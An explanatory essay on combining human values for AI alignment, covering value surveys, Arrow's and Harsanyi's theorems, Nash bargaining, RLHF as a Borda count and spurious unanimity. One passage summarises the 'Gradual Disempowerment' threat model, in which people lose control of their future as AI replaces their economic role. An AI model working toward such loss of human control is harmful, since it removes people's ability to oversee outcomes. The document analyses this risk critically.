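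The spread grew between the 1990s and the 2000s even among 33 countries that took part in every decade from the 1990s to the 2010s, so the increase does not seem to come only from later waves covering more of the world. The spread among them did not clearly grow after that, so divergence seems to have slowed. Some of the largest increases are on homosexuality, divorce and abortion, the three questions that did best in Sokolov's tests. This makes it less likely that the whole trend is an artefact of measurement.

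The World Values Survey describes humanity as being in the middle of "an emancipatory moral progression", driven by prosperity, education and longer lives. This is compatible with the finding that countries are moving apart, because the world average can rise while they do, but wealth does not have the same effect everywhere. Canada and Hong Kong both roughly doubled their income per person between 2000 and 2020. On a scale from 0 to 1, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them grew by half. Neighbouring countries have become more alike relative to distant ones.

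Divergence between countries doesn't imply divergence within them. The spread of answers among citizens has risen in some countries and fallen in others, with no general trend. In the United States, groups of politically like-minded citizens moved further apart between 2008 and 2020. An analyst comparing national averages would miss this if the groups moved in opposite directions.

### Candidates for shared values

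The questions that best separate countries are poorly suited to finding what they agree on. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) searched anthropologists' records of 60 societies for moral judgements about seven kinds of cooperation: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting property. Of the 962 judgements they found, 961 treated the behaviour as good.

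This is strong evidence that these behaviours are widely admired, but it doesn't show how people rank them when they conflict. Two societies can both praise helping family and treating strangers fairly, yet disagree about whether an official should give a cousin a job. In the terms used for the train routes, they share some values but not a value system, and perhaps not a grounding either.

Human rights texts offer more specific candidates, such as freedom from torture. In 1948, 48 states voted for the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, none voted against it, and eight abstained. But most of Africa and much of Asia were still under colonial rule and had no vote of their own. The 1993 Vienna declaration, which reaffirmed the earlier text, is less open to this objection because 171 states adopted it. Still, adoption by governments, like their other votes at the United Nations, is weak evidence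 of what they or their citizens would give up to honour either text.

### Who is missing

The World Values Survey aims to represent adults living in private homes, so its samples exclude children, prisoners and people sleeping rough. It may also reach too few indigenous people. National teams must raise the money for their own fieldwork, so which countries appear depends partly on who can find funding. In 2025 the survey was still seeking researchers for many countries in Central America, sub-Saharan Africa, South-East Asia and the Middle East. The anthropological records cover only societies that an anthropologist chose to study.

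No sample can include future people, who may greatly outnumber everyone alive. An analyst could ask present people to speak for them, but the answers would show only how much today's population cares about its descendants. Future people's values are also hard to predict, since they depend partly on what we do now. For example, children may come to love either a reservoir or a restored marsh, depending on which they grow up beside.

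The surveys also omit some of the questions that matter most for very long-term choices. One is how many people would have to flourish to justify creating a world in which 100 others suffer terribly. Ana might say a million, while Ben might say that no number is enough. People's answers may be unstable, as with other unfamiliar survey questions, but we can't infer them from a map built from views on divorce and national pride.

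### How a system can go where few people want

Even a perfect survey of everyone would not show where the world is heading. Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) explains why using the example of a lake with a thousand fish farms. Each farm would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but its waste costs every farm, including itself, $1 a month. A filter that stops one farm's waste costs $300 a month to run.

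| What the farms do | Monthly profit |
|---|---|
| All run filters | $700 each |
| One switches its filter off | $999 for that farm, $699 for the others |
| None run filters | $0 each |
| One farm alone runs a filter | −$299 for that farm, $1 for the others |

A farm gains $299 by switching its filter off, whatever the others do. If every owner does so, they all end up with nothing, although they would all prefer the first row. An analyst could not predict this outcome from the thousand owners' utility functions without also knowing the rules under which they compete.

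Markets can have the same effect through customers. If the water company leaves room in its reservoir for floodwater, it has less water to sell and must charge more. A factory downstream may then buy from a cheaper supplier, even if its owner would hate the valley to flood.

Selection doesn't require anyone to respond to incentives. Imagine ten water companies whose directors never change their minds. Five keep their reservoirs full, charge less and win new contracts, while the other five gradually go out of business. Full reservoirs become the norm, though no director has come to care less about floods.

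The fish farmers could avoid this outcome by agreeing to fine anyone who switches off a filter. The political economist Elinor Ostrom documented fisheries and irrigation systems whose users had enforced similar rules for generations. This is harder for states, because they have no higher authority to collect the fines.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and co-authors, applies this reasoning to AI. It argues that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and cultural movements need followers. This need gives people influence beyond their votes, since a government that badly mistreats its workforce loses revenue.

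If AI systems can do the same work as people more cheaply, organisations that rely on people will tend to lose to competitors that don't. Governments could draw more of their revenue from automated companies and so have less reason to keep citizens healthy, educated or content. These changes could reinforce one another, because companies that no longer need workers might use their wealth to shape laws and public opinion. People could lose control of their future this way without any AI system trying to seize power.

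The paper argues its case but does not measure how far this has gone. The argument is weakest where it infers that people who become unnecessary also become powerless. Pensioners in many countries do little paid work yet remain politically powerful, because they vote and own property. But their states still depend on other people's work, so their position is limited evidence about a state that depends on nobody's work. The outcome may depend on whether voting and property rights can survive once those who enforce them no longer need the people who hold them.

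### Does the world economy have a target?

A system can have a target without having a decision-maker, as a thermostat does, so an analyst can also apply the disturbance test to the world economy. The obvious candidate for its target is higher output. The pandemic reduced world output by about 3 per cent in 2020, and by the end of 2021 output had passed its earlier level.

That recovery is weaker evidence than it looks, because governments spent heavily and central banks held interest rates down to bring it about. They wanted higher output themselves, so the recovery doesn't show that the system has a target beyond theirs. A better test would be what happens when important participants stop wanting growth. If a large country deliberately limited its output and others overtook it, bought up its companies and pushed it to reverse course, growth would look like a target of the system. If others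 copied it, growth would look more like a choice that many governments happen to share.

The historical evidence is mixed. Competition has often forced reluctant states to industrialise, if only to pay for an army. But workers in most rich countries now work far fewer hours than workers did in 1900, so people have taken some of the productivity gains as free time instead of output. Families have also become smaller as countries have grown richer, which is not what one would expect if selection simply favoured whoever had the most children. "Drift" is therefore a safer word than "target" for the world's overall direction. It implies only that current incentives push things a certain way, not that the system would resist a change of course.

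Output and reported values overlap because growth pays for much of what people say they want. In the trade-off study described earlier, Americans gave most aspects of life related to money and health several times the average weight. But output measures what people produce and sell, not how well it serves them. If a flood wrecks Chloe's house, the $40,000 she pays builders to repair it adds to output, while the loss of her family photographs subtracts nothing. Instagram's advertising revenue also adds to output, even though the average student in the campus experiment would have paid for everyone there to leave the app. A better dam could reduce spending on repairs and still leave everyone in the valley better off.

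Growth can also change the values used to judge it. It seems to have encouraged self-expression in the West and has brought different changes elsewhere. A survey in 2060 will partly record how decades of growth have changed people's values, just as a survey of Ana partly records the effect of the water company's advertising. Even if most people then approve of their world, the analyst will need surveys from the 2020s to find out whether anyone wanted it beforehand.

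## Combining individual values into a collective one

Even a perfect survey of everyone's values would not settle what the valley should build, because somebody still has to combine many people's rankings into one. The obvious method, majority voting, can fail with only three people. Suppose Ben has had a good offer for his house and now ranks relocation first.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
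| Ana | Wetland | Relocation | Dam |
| Ben | Relocation | Dam | Wetland |
| Chloe | Dam | Wetland | Relocation |

Ana and Chloe prefer the wetland to relocation, Ana and Ben prefer relocation to the dam, and Ben and Chloe prefer the dam to the wetland. The majority's preferences form a cycle, as they did over the flood siren. If the council holds two votes, with the winner of the first facing the remaining option, the chair can decide the result by choosing the order. The dam wins if the first vote is between the wetland and relocation, and the wetland wins if the first vote is between relocation and the dam.

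### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every other way of combining rankings has some defect too. With at least three options and at least two people, no rule meets all of these conditions:

- The rule works for every combination of rankings that people might have.
- The collective ranking is always complete and transitive.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too (the Pareto principle).
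- The collective order of two options depends only on how each person ranks those two (the independence of irrelevant alternatives).
- There is no dictator, meaning someone whose preferences always become the collective's, whatever everyone else wants.

Majority voting fails the second condition because its rankings can form a cycle, which isn't transitive. A rule that ranks one option above another only when everyone agrees also fails it, because it leaves most pairs unranked.

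The Borda count fails the fourth condition. With three options, each voter gives two points to their favourite, one to the next and none to the last. In the valley example, every option gets three points. If Ben alone changes his ranking, swapping his top two so that the dam is first and relocation second, the dam beats the wetland by four points to three, even though no voter has changed their preference between the dam and the wetland.

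The number of options someone ranks between two others is a poor clue to how much they care about the difference, because it depends on which options are on the ballot. This weakens any defence of the Borda count that relies on that clue.

### What comparisons between people add

The economist Amartya Sen traced much of the difficulty to how little information Arrow's framework lets a rule use. A ranking doesn't show whether Chloe stands to lose her home or only her view. In 1970 Sen showed that replacing rankings with utility functions doesn't remove the impossibility if nobody can compare one person's utilities with another's.

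Comparisons of levels or units do allow new rules. Suppose the analyst trusts the following scores, on a scale that means the same for everyone:

| | Dam | Wetland | Relocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40 | 90 | 85 |
| Ben | 50 | 45 | 60 |
| Chloe | 60 | 24 | 20 |
| Total | 150 | 159 | **165** |
| Worst-off resident | **40** | 24 | 20 |

Adding up the scores favours relocation, and giving priority to the worst-off resident favours the dam. Neither rule can rank the options in a circle, because each gives every option a single number.

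These scores show why the two rules need different comparisons. Suppose the analyst can compare residents' gains and losses but not their levels, so that all of Chloe's scores might be 50 points too low. Raising them would add 50 to every option's total, so relocation would still have the highest total. But Chloe would no longer be the worst-off resident under any option, and the worst-off rule would switch from the dam to relocation. If instead the analyst can compare only levels, replacing every score by its logarithm would preserve all the information about who is better off than whom. The worst-off rule would still choose the dam, but the dam would now also have the highest total.

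Comparisons therefore remove the impossibility without showing which rule to use.

### Harsanyi's weighted sum

Harsanyi offered an argument for adding in 1955. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2014), in *Harsanyi's aggregation theorem with incomplete preferences*, state his theorem precisely. Suppose every individual has preferences over lotteries that satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and so does society. Then society is indifferent whenever every individual is indifferent if and only if

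society's utility = θ₁u₁ + θ₂u₂ + … + θₙuₙ + a constant,

where each u is one person's utility function and each θ is a fixed weight. If society must also rate one lottery at least as high as another whenever everyone does, no weight can be negative.

To see where the sum comes from, consider only Ana and Chloe. Suppose society assigns 12 to an outcome that gives Ana a utility of 1 and Chloe 0, and 8 to an outcome that gives Ana 0 and Chloe 1. An even lottery between the two gives each person an expected utility of 0.5. Society also maximises expected utility, so it must value this lottery at 10, halfway between 12 and 8. Ana and Chloe are both indifferent between the lottery and any certain outcome that gives each of them 0.5, so society must value that outcome at 10 too. The same reasoning applies to every other lottery, so society's utility must be a linear function of Ana's and Chloe's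 utilities. If an outcome that gives both of them 0 is worth 0, society's utility must be 12 × Ana's utility + 8 × Chloe's.

Arrow's theorem doesn't forbid this. Harsanyi considered one fixed set of individual preferences, and the weights may change if those preferences do.

The theorem does not determine the weights. A society that gives Ana a weight of 1 and everyone else 0 meets all the conditions just stated. If society must also prefer any change that benefits someone and harms nobody, every weight must be positive, but a weight could still be as small as one in a million. Choosing the weights therefore requires an interpersonal comparison or a method of normalisation.

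McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2020), in *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility*, distinguish two results that often go by the same name. The first uses no interpersonal comparisons and yields a weighted sum of utilities. The second assumes such comparisons, yields an unweighted sum of utilities on a common scale, and is the only one of the two that looks like utilitarianism.

### Is it utilitarianism?

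Sen and the economist John Weymark objected that even the plain sum may not be what utilitarians mean. Classical utilitarians want to add up welfare, but Harsanyi's utilities describe people's preferences among lotteries, and the two can differ. Suppose Chloe's welfare could be 0, 25 or 100, and she finds a certain 25 exactly as good as an even chance of 0 or 100. On a scale from 0 to 1, her utilities are then 0, 0.5 and 1. In a sum of utilities, her rise from 0 to 25 counts as much as her rise from 25 to 100, though the second adds three times as much welfare.

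One reply is that nobody has an independent way to measure that 25. If the only evidence about the size of Chloe's gains comes from the risks she would take for them, her welfare at the middle outcome is 50. The reply fails if there is other evidence, such as a common scale for happiness. McCarthy and colleagues stay neutral, but point out that if Sen and Weymark are right, it is unclear why utilitarians should accept expected utility theory. They also prove a version of the theorem that doesn't rely on that theory.

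A weighted sum can still guide the decision about the valley, but this dispute means the analyst shouldn't report it as the amount of well-being each option would produce.

Ngo raises a different problem, using two people who both love cake. Suppose each person's utility equals the share of the cake they get. If the first person gets a share s and has a weight of w, and the second has a weight of 1 − w, the weighted sum is

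w·s + (1 − w)(1 − s) = (1 − w) + (2w − 1)s.

If w is above one half, the sum is highest when the first person gets the whole cake, and if w is below one half, it is highest when the second person does. At exactly one half, the sum is the same for every division. No choice of weights makes an even split better than every other division.

Utilitarians usually reply that real people enjoy the first slice more than the tenth. If each person's utility is the square root of their share, splitting the cake evenly between two people gives a total utility of 1.41, while giving it all to one person gives 1. This reply works for cake and for money.

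Diminishing marginal utility gives no reason to share chances equally when a good is indivisible. Suppose the valley has one dry building plot, and Ana and Chloe want it equally. Each person's expected utility rises in a straight line with her chance of getting the plot. If both have equal weight, tossing a coin therefore ranks no higher than giving Ana the plot because she knows the mayor. McCarthy and colleagues describe this indifference to equality as integral to Harsanyi's approach.

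Favouritism often causes resentment and corrupts councils, and a utilitarian can include these harms in a full description of the outcomes. But many people would think the coin toss fairer even if nobody ever found out about the mayor. To capture that view in a sum, the analyst would have to count unfairness itself as a bad outcome.

### When people's preferences have gaps

Harsanyi assumed complete preferences. Danan and colleagues extend his theorem to incomplete preferences, using a set of utility functions for each person, as described earlier, and another set for society. Under a technical condition, each function in society's set is a weighted sum of functions, one from each person's set.

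Before his offer, Ben was sure only that safety deserved a weight between 0.4 and 0.7. At one end of that range the wetland beat the dam by 1.4 points, and at the other the dam beat the wetland by 1.3. If Ana prefers the wetland by 2 points on the same scale, and their scores are added with equal weight, the wetland leads by between 0.7 and 3.4 points. The pair then has a clear collective preference even though Ben has none. If Ana prefers the wetland by only 1 point, the total could favour the wetland by as much as 2.4 points or the dam by as much as 0.3, so the pair has no clear preference either.

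Society could use just one function from Ben's set, the one with a safety weight of 0.7, and still satisfy the Pareto principle. That would close the gap, but it would also settle a question Ben had left open.

Society's ranking can also have gaps when its members' rankings have none, because society may use several sets of weights. Suppose an analyst knows only that one unit of Ana's utility is worth between 0.7 and 1.2 units of Chloe's. As the earlier calculation showed, the wetland beats the dam only above 0.9 but beats relocation and doing nothing throughout that range. The analyst can rule out relocation and doing nothing, and leave the dam and the wetland unranked. Danan and colleagues note that the same mathematics applies when people's preferences are complete but an observer has only partly identified them.

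### Bargaining without a common unit

If nobody can agree on weights, the residents can bargain. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a solution for two people that needs no common unit. It does need a disagreement point, which is what happens if they fail to agree. The solution is the option, or lottery over options, with the highest product of gains:

(Ana's utility − her utility if talks fail) × (Chloe's utility − her utility if talks fail).

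Doubling all of Chloe's utilities doubles every product and leaves the order of the options unchanged. Adding a constant to them has no effect, because it cancels out in the subtraction. Nash showed that this is the only solution that is unaffected by such rescaling, never selects an option when another would be better for both people, treats the two people alike if their positions are alike, and stays the same when unchosen options are removed.

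Ana's utilities from the earlier example were 0 for the dam, 1 for the wetland, 0.9 for relocation and 0 for doing nothing. Chloe's were 1, 0.1, 0 and 0.1. The solution depends heavily on the disagreement point:

| If talks fail | Nash's solution |
|---|---|
| Nothing happens | An even chance of the dam and the wetland |
| The water company builds the dam anyway | The dam |
| The government relocates everyone | The wetland |

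In the first case, if p is the chance that the dam is built, Ana gains 1 − p and Chloe gains 0.9p, and the product of their gains is highest at p = 0.5. A smaller dam with some wetland might do as well if both residents liked it as much as the lottery. In the second case, Chloe would get her favourite without a deal, so Ana has nothing to offer. In the third, Chloe's fallback is so bad that she accepts the wetland, which she likes barely more than relocation.

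Nash's product also favours an even split of the cake, since s(1 − s) is highest at one half. But to do so, it has to violate Harsanyi's condition that collective preferences maximise expected utility. The product is higher for a coin toss for the whole cake than for giving the cake to either person, while an expected utility maximiser can never rank a lottery above its best prize.

The main weakness of Nash's solution is that it takes the disagreement point as given. If the water company can credibly threaten to build the dam, it gets a better deal because of the threat. The solution predicts fairly well what equally skilled negotiators might accept, but it is a fair way to decide only if the disagreement point is fair.

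### Averaging weights on values

When an analyst has recorded people's weights on named values, another possibility is to combine the weights themselves. Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, look for the consensus that lies closest to everyone. For a single weight, they choose the S that minimises

a₁|x₁ − S|ᵖ + a₂|x₂ − S|ᵖ + … + aₙ|xₙ − S|ᵖ.

Here each x is one person's weight on the value, a is that person's influence, and p determines how much large disagreements count. Statisticians call this ℓp-regression.

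Suppose five residents with equal influence give nature weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9.

| p | Consensus | Total distance from residents | Largest distance from any resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 (the median) | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.34 (the mean) | 1.12 | 0.56 |
| Infinity | 0.5 (midway between the extremes) | 1.60 | 0.40 |

As p rises, the consensus moves away from the cluster of four and towards the one resident who cares most about nature. At p = infinity, only the two extreme residents affect the consensus, so it would still be 0.5 if a thousand more people joined at 0.2.

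Lera-Leri and colleagues call p = 1 utilitarian and p = infinity egalitarian, but both names can mislead. If people share a grounding and value each option by its weighted total, adding up their utilities ranks the options the same way as averaging their weights, which is the p = 2 rule. Harsanyi's utilitarian sum therefore corresponds to p = 2, with each person's weights adding up to 1. The p = infinity rule protects whoever holds the most unusual opinion, who may also be the richest person in the group.

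The researchers tried the method on 34 countries in the European Values Study. They measured each country's preference for religiosity over permissiveness by the share of people who called religion important in their lives. A follow-up paper, *Aggregating value systems for decision support* (Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues, 2024), adds results for p = 2 and p = 3. A result above 0.5 means that religiosity comes first in the consensus.

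| p | Countries count equally | Countries count by population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.504 | 0.444 |
| 2 | 0.535 | 0.495 |
| 3 | 0.548 | 0.521 |
| Infinity | 0.580 | 0.580 |

With countries weighted by population, permissiveness ranks first for "Europe" at p = 2 but religiosity ranks first at p = 3, even though the answers are the same. The bottom row is the midpoint between Georgia (0.94) and the Czech Republic (0.22), so the other 32 countries don't affect it.

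The method also combines groundings. With equal influence and p = 1, the consensus is that adoption by same-sex couples slightly *reduces* permissiveness, with a score of −0.054 on a scale from −1 to 1. This makes little sense as a statement about what permissiveness means, because of the data used. The researchers grounded permissiveness in the opinions of non-religious people, so the score measures whether those people approve of such couples as parents. They present the study as a simplified illustration, and it shouldn't be used as evidence of what Europeans value.

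Their second case comes from a Dutch municipality that asked residents about energy policy in 2020. Residents divided 100 points among six policies and explained their choices. The researchers used these answers to estimate how 795 people ranked five values. At p = 2, cost-effectiveness came first and protecting nature and the landscape came second. At p = infinity, all five values tied for third place.

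The consensus on which values mattered to which policies was even less informative. The most common link, between leadership and having the municipality take charge, appeared in 45 per cent of people's answers. Since no link had a majority, p = 1 set every link to zero. Using p = infinity set every link to one half, so only the average preserved the differences between links.

The same thing can happen with weights. If Ana puts all her weight on safety, Ben all his on nature and Chloe all hers on attachment to place, the median weight on every value is zero, while the mean weight on each of the three is one third.

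### Pooled comparisons are votes

Developers of language models combine people's values too, often without choosing a rule. In RLHF, they usually fit one set of Bradley–Terry scores to many people's pooled comparisons. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that this amounts to a Borda count. With enough data, and if each answer's score can be set freely, the fitted scores rank answers by how often a random person prefers each one to a random alternative.

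Fitting adjusts each answer's score until its predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, equals its actual win rate. Predicted win rates rise with scores, so the order of the scores must match the order of the actual win rates. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces this equality to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournaments. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed what it implies when the people making the comparisons want different things.

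They give the example of a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students. Suppose this information lowers utility by one point for 80 per cent of users and raises it by ten points for the other 20 per cent. Including it raises average utility by 1.2 points, but answers that include it lose most comparisons, so training makes the chatbot mention it less.

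The Borda count can also favour answers that nobody likes much. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, illustrate this with three equally common types of reader:

| | Short summary | Medium summary | Long summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Type C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average, but it beats each of the others in about 50.3 per cent of comparisons, so it gets the highest score. Training can magnify this tiny margin by making the model more likely to give the top-scoring answer.

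The result can even depend on which answers the developer includes. In another of their examples, raising one answer's share of the sample from 2 to 4 per cent reverses the order of two others. The same can happen in the valley, where the Borda count was a three-way tie. If the engineers add an earth dam that everyone ranks just below the original one, and first place now earns three points, the original dam wins with six points, ahead of relocation with five and the wetland with four. This matters in practice because language models produce many near-copies of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers in crowded regions, much as near-duplicate options could share a weight when rescaling by variance.

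Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, explain why strong preferences count for too little. Under certain assumptions about the data, pooled training averages people's preferences, weighting each person by how unpredictable their choices are. For a single comparison, this weight is the probability of choosing one answer times the probability of choosing the other. Someone who picks an answer 60 per cent of the time gets a weight of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, while someone who picks it 99 per cent of the time gets about 0.01.

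### Alternatives to pooling

Developers can't fix this just by collecting more anonymous comparisons. Shirali and colleagues prove that such data can't identify the answer with the highest average utility, because a majority with weak preferences and a minority with strong ones can produce the same win rates as a population with quite different intensities of preference. Researchers disagree about what to do instead, partly because they have different goals.

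Aouad and colleagues keep the data anonymous and change how they fit the model. Their method rewards the model only for predicting which answer people choose, not how often they choose it. If people's preferences are spread symmetrically around the average, the majority's choice always matches the average preference, and the method recovers the right order. In simulations based on real users, it cut disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12 to 8 per cent. But the students who need Pell Grants are a small group with strong preferences on one side, so preferences aren't symmetric and the method would still favour the majority's choice.

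Shirali and colleagues want developers to know which comparisons came from the same person. With even two comparisons per person, a developer can estimate how much people differ and partly correct the scores. Halpern and colleagues report that, under some assumptions, two per person are also enough to identify the different types of people in a population. A developer could then apply any rule for combining their values. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, argue for comparisons among three answers instead of two.

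With that information, a developer still has to choose a rule. Shirali and colleagues favour the average. They prove that, under weak conditions, only a weighted sum of people's utilities ranks answers the same way for every set of utilities that fits the comparisons. The worst-off rule fails this test because it depends on people's utility levels, which comparisons don't reveal. This is a good argument against the worst-off rule when comparisons are the only evidence, but it doesn't apply to Nash's product of gains, which uses only differences in utility from a fallback answer.

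Halpern and colleagues discuss the maximal lottery, a method that doesn't require utilities. It picks answers at random, with probabilities chosen so that no other answer or lottery would beat it in a majority vote on average. In the valley's circle, it gives the dam, the wetland and relocation a one-third chance each. No rule based on one anonymous comparison per person can guarantee a smaller worst-case loss of average utility. The method is more attractive for a chatbot, which answers millions of questions, than for a valley making a single decision.

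Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, start from people's welfare. They assume that utilities are weighted sums of known features of each answer, and that users ask the same kinds of questions as appeared in training. Under these assumptions, a model trained on pooled comparisons has the same average effect on everyone as one that picks a random labeller for each question and copies their choice. This is compatible with the Borda result, which concerns the order of the scores, not the average effect of a model that sometimes picks lower-scoring answers.

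Their alternative is to maximise total welfare while keeping everyone above a chosen floor. Mathematically, this is Harsanyi's weighted sum with extra weight for anyone who would otherwise fall below the floor. They tested it on the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared chatbot answers. Both pooled training and maximising total welfare left some people worse off than a model that chose at random would have. Adding a floor prevented losses beyond the chosen level but lowered the average somewhat, mostly because a few people's preferences conflicted with everyone else's.

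Setting a floor on how badly anyone may fare rules out some options, but choosing among the rest can still require weights. Suppose the valley's residents decide that no one may end up worse off than if nothing were done. Judging by Ana's and Chloe's utilities, that rules out relocation, which Chloe likes less than doing nothing. It permits both the dam and the wetland, and the choice between them still depends on how much weight Ana's gain gets relative to Chloe's.

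## Separating disagreement about facts from disagreement about values

Suppose Ana wants the dam and Ben wants the wetland. Ben may care less than Ana about safety, or he may expect fewer floods. A hydrologist could settle a disagreement about how many floods to expect, but no voting rule could. The analyst should therefore find out whether the residents disagree about facts or values before combining their preferences.

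### Diagnosing a dispute

The analyst can test each possible source of a dispute by asking about it while holding the others fixed.

| Possible source | What to ask Ana and Ben | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Different beliefs | How likely is a major flood? Which option would you choose if the chance were 10 per cent, or 50? | Their forecasts differ, but they choose alike when given the same forecast |
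| Different meanings | Which is safer, a shallow flood every year or a disaster once a century? | Both value "safety" but order the outcomes differently |
| Different weights | How much marsh would you give up to protect ten more homes? | They agree about the outcomes but accept different trade-offs |
| Different views of who counts | Would you change your mind if the water went to a town downstream instead? | Only one of them changes their answer |
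| Several acceptable answers | Which options could you live with? | Their favourites differ but their lists overlap |

Starting with beliefs makes sense because they affect the other answers. If Ben refuses to give up any marsh to protect homes, he may be assuming that the homes are already safe. The analyst should also ask for forecasts before mentioning the dam, since people who dislike a project may understate the problem it would solve.

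A dispute can have more than one source. Suppose the dam is worth 100 points for safety if a major flood comes and nothing otherwise, while the wetland is worth 30 points for nature either way. Ana puts the chance of a flood at 50 per cent and gives safety a weight of 0.6 and nature 0.4. Ben puts the chance at 10 per cent and reverses the weights. With Ana's weights and forecast, the dam leads by 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 30 = 18 points. The other combinations are:

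| Dam's lead over the wetland | If the chance is 50% | If the chance is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's weights | +18 | −6 |
| Ben's weights | +2 | −14 |

Ana and Ben have different weights, but if they both accepted either forecast, they would choose the same option. Their weights lead to different choices only if the chance of a flood is between 20 and 45 per cent. The analyst therefore can't tell whether their dispute is about facts or values without knowing roughly how likely a flood is.

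### When several answers are acceptable

People can seem to disagree because they were asked only for their favourite answer. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in judgements of chatbot answers. The study used 107 questions on topics such as religion, language and work, each with three answers. For each question, three of the 20 Malaysian participants marked each answer as acceptable or not and gave a reason. They could accept any number of the answers, including all or none.

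On 85 of the 107 questions (79 per cent), at least two answers were each acceptable to a majority. Keeping only the most accepted answer to each question would hide this. The answers labelled A were the most accepted on 57 questions, those labelled B on 36 and those labelled C on 14, but A answers were acceptable to a majority on 79 questions, B answers on 80 and C answers on 73.

The 79 per cent figure mostly reflects participants' willingness to accept many answers. They accepted 65 per cent of all the answers they saw, and if they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80 per cent of questions would still have had two or more answers with majority support.

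The participants' written reasons are better evidence that the extra answers had merit. On a question about using Malay in a private company, all three participants accepted a practical answer. Two also accepted another answer because it explained the tension between national identity and office custom.

Some of these cases are really differences in meaning. People can date Malaysia's independence to 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaya joined with other territories to form Malaysia. They can accept both dates once they specify which country they mean.

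In the valley, a list of acceptable options might reveal one that nobody ranks first but everyone could live with. The analyst should still ask what each person means by "acceptable", which could range from "almost as good as my favourite" to "not worth a fight".

### Agreement for opposite reasons

People can also agree on an option while disagreeing about everything that matters to the choice. Suppose a dam might bring hotels and shops to the valley. Ana would welcome them, but Ben moved there for the quiet.

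| | If development comes | If it does not | Chance they give it | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | +10 | −10 | 90% | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = +8 |
| Ben | −10 | +10 | 10% | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = +8 |

Both want the dam, and each expects to gain 8. But the chance of development, p, is the same for both of them. Ana's expected gain is therefore 20p − 10 and Ben's is 10 − 20p, which add up to zero for any p. If building the dam also costs each of them 1, they both still want it, although together they are certain to lose 2.

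People sometimes agree on a choice because their disagreements about facts and about values cancel out. Mongin (2015) calls this spurious unanimity in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*. In his example, a poor country is deciding whether to build a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some citizens want the bridge because they expect it to end the old way of life, and the rest want it because they expect the old way of life to survive. The obituary *Philippe Mongin* gives another example, in which two sides agree to go to war because each is confident of winning.

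Such cases are a problem for Harsanyi's weighted sum, because he assumed that everyone agreed on the chances in each lottery. Suppose society counts Ana's gains twice as much as Ben's and puts the chance of development at 70 per cent. Ana's expected gain is then 4 and Ben's is −4, so the dam scores 2 × 4 − 4 = +4, and society also favours it.

Under a different project, Ana would gain 2 if development comes and lose 8 if it doesn't, while Ben would lose 2 if it comes and gain 8 if it doesn't. By their own forecasts, Ana expects to gain 1 and Ben expects to gain 7. At a 70 per cent chance of development, Ana's expected gain is −1 and Ben's is +1, so society scores the project at −1 and rejects something both residents want. To accept every project of this kind while favouring Ana, society would have to put the chance of development at 90 per cent or more, which means siding with her about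 the facts as well as about whose gains matter more.

Mongin proved a general version of this in 1995. Suppose that society and each of its members maximise expected utility, and that the members' beliefs and values differ enough. If society must prefer whatever all its members prefer (the Pareto principle), it has to adopt one person's probabilities or one person's utilities. Under a stronger version of the principle, no consistent social preference exists.

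### Should such unanimity bind?

Mongin thinks unanimity of this kind gives an observer no reason to favour the project, because the observer's reasons have to come from the citizens' reasons, which conflict. Broome rejects the Pareto principle altogether. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), in a passage reproduced on the page *Pareto principle*, he says it mixes two better principles. One links what people prefer to what should happen, as democracy does, and the other links what is good for each person to what is good overall.

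Broome's distinction applies to the dam. If Ana and Ben were the only people affected and were paying for it themselves, they would have a strong claim to build it, because the decision would be theirs. But the analyst shouldn't report that the dam serves their values, since their gains cancel out on any shared forecast. The national government also shouldn't treat their agreement as a reason to pay for the dam.

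One possible repair is to require society to follow a unanimous preference only when people agree about both the probabilities and the values behind it. Mongin shows that this avoids the impossibility, because society can then combine preferences without a dictator, but that the repaired principle can still go wrong.

An urn holds 90 black balls and 10 white ones. Ana and Ben each draw a ball in private and put it back. Someone then offers both of them a bet that pays $10 if the total number of white balls drawn is odd and costs $10 if it is even. If both drew white, each thinks the other probably drew black, which would make the total one, so both want the bet. They agree about the odds and about the value of money. But an observer who knows the set-up can work out from their eagerness that both drew white, so the total is two and both will lose.

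If Ana and Ben heard each other's answers before betting, they could work this out too. The analyst should therefore let people share their evidence before counting their agreement as support.

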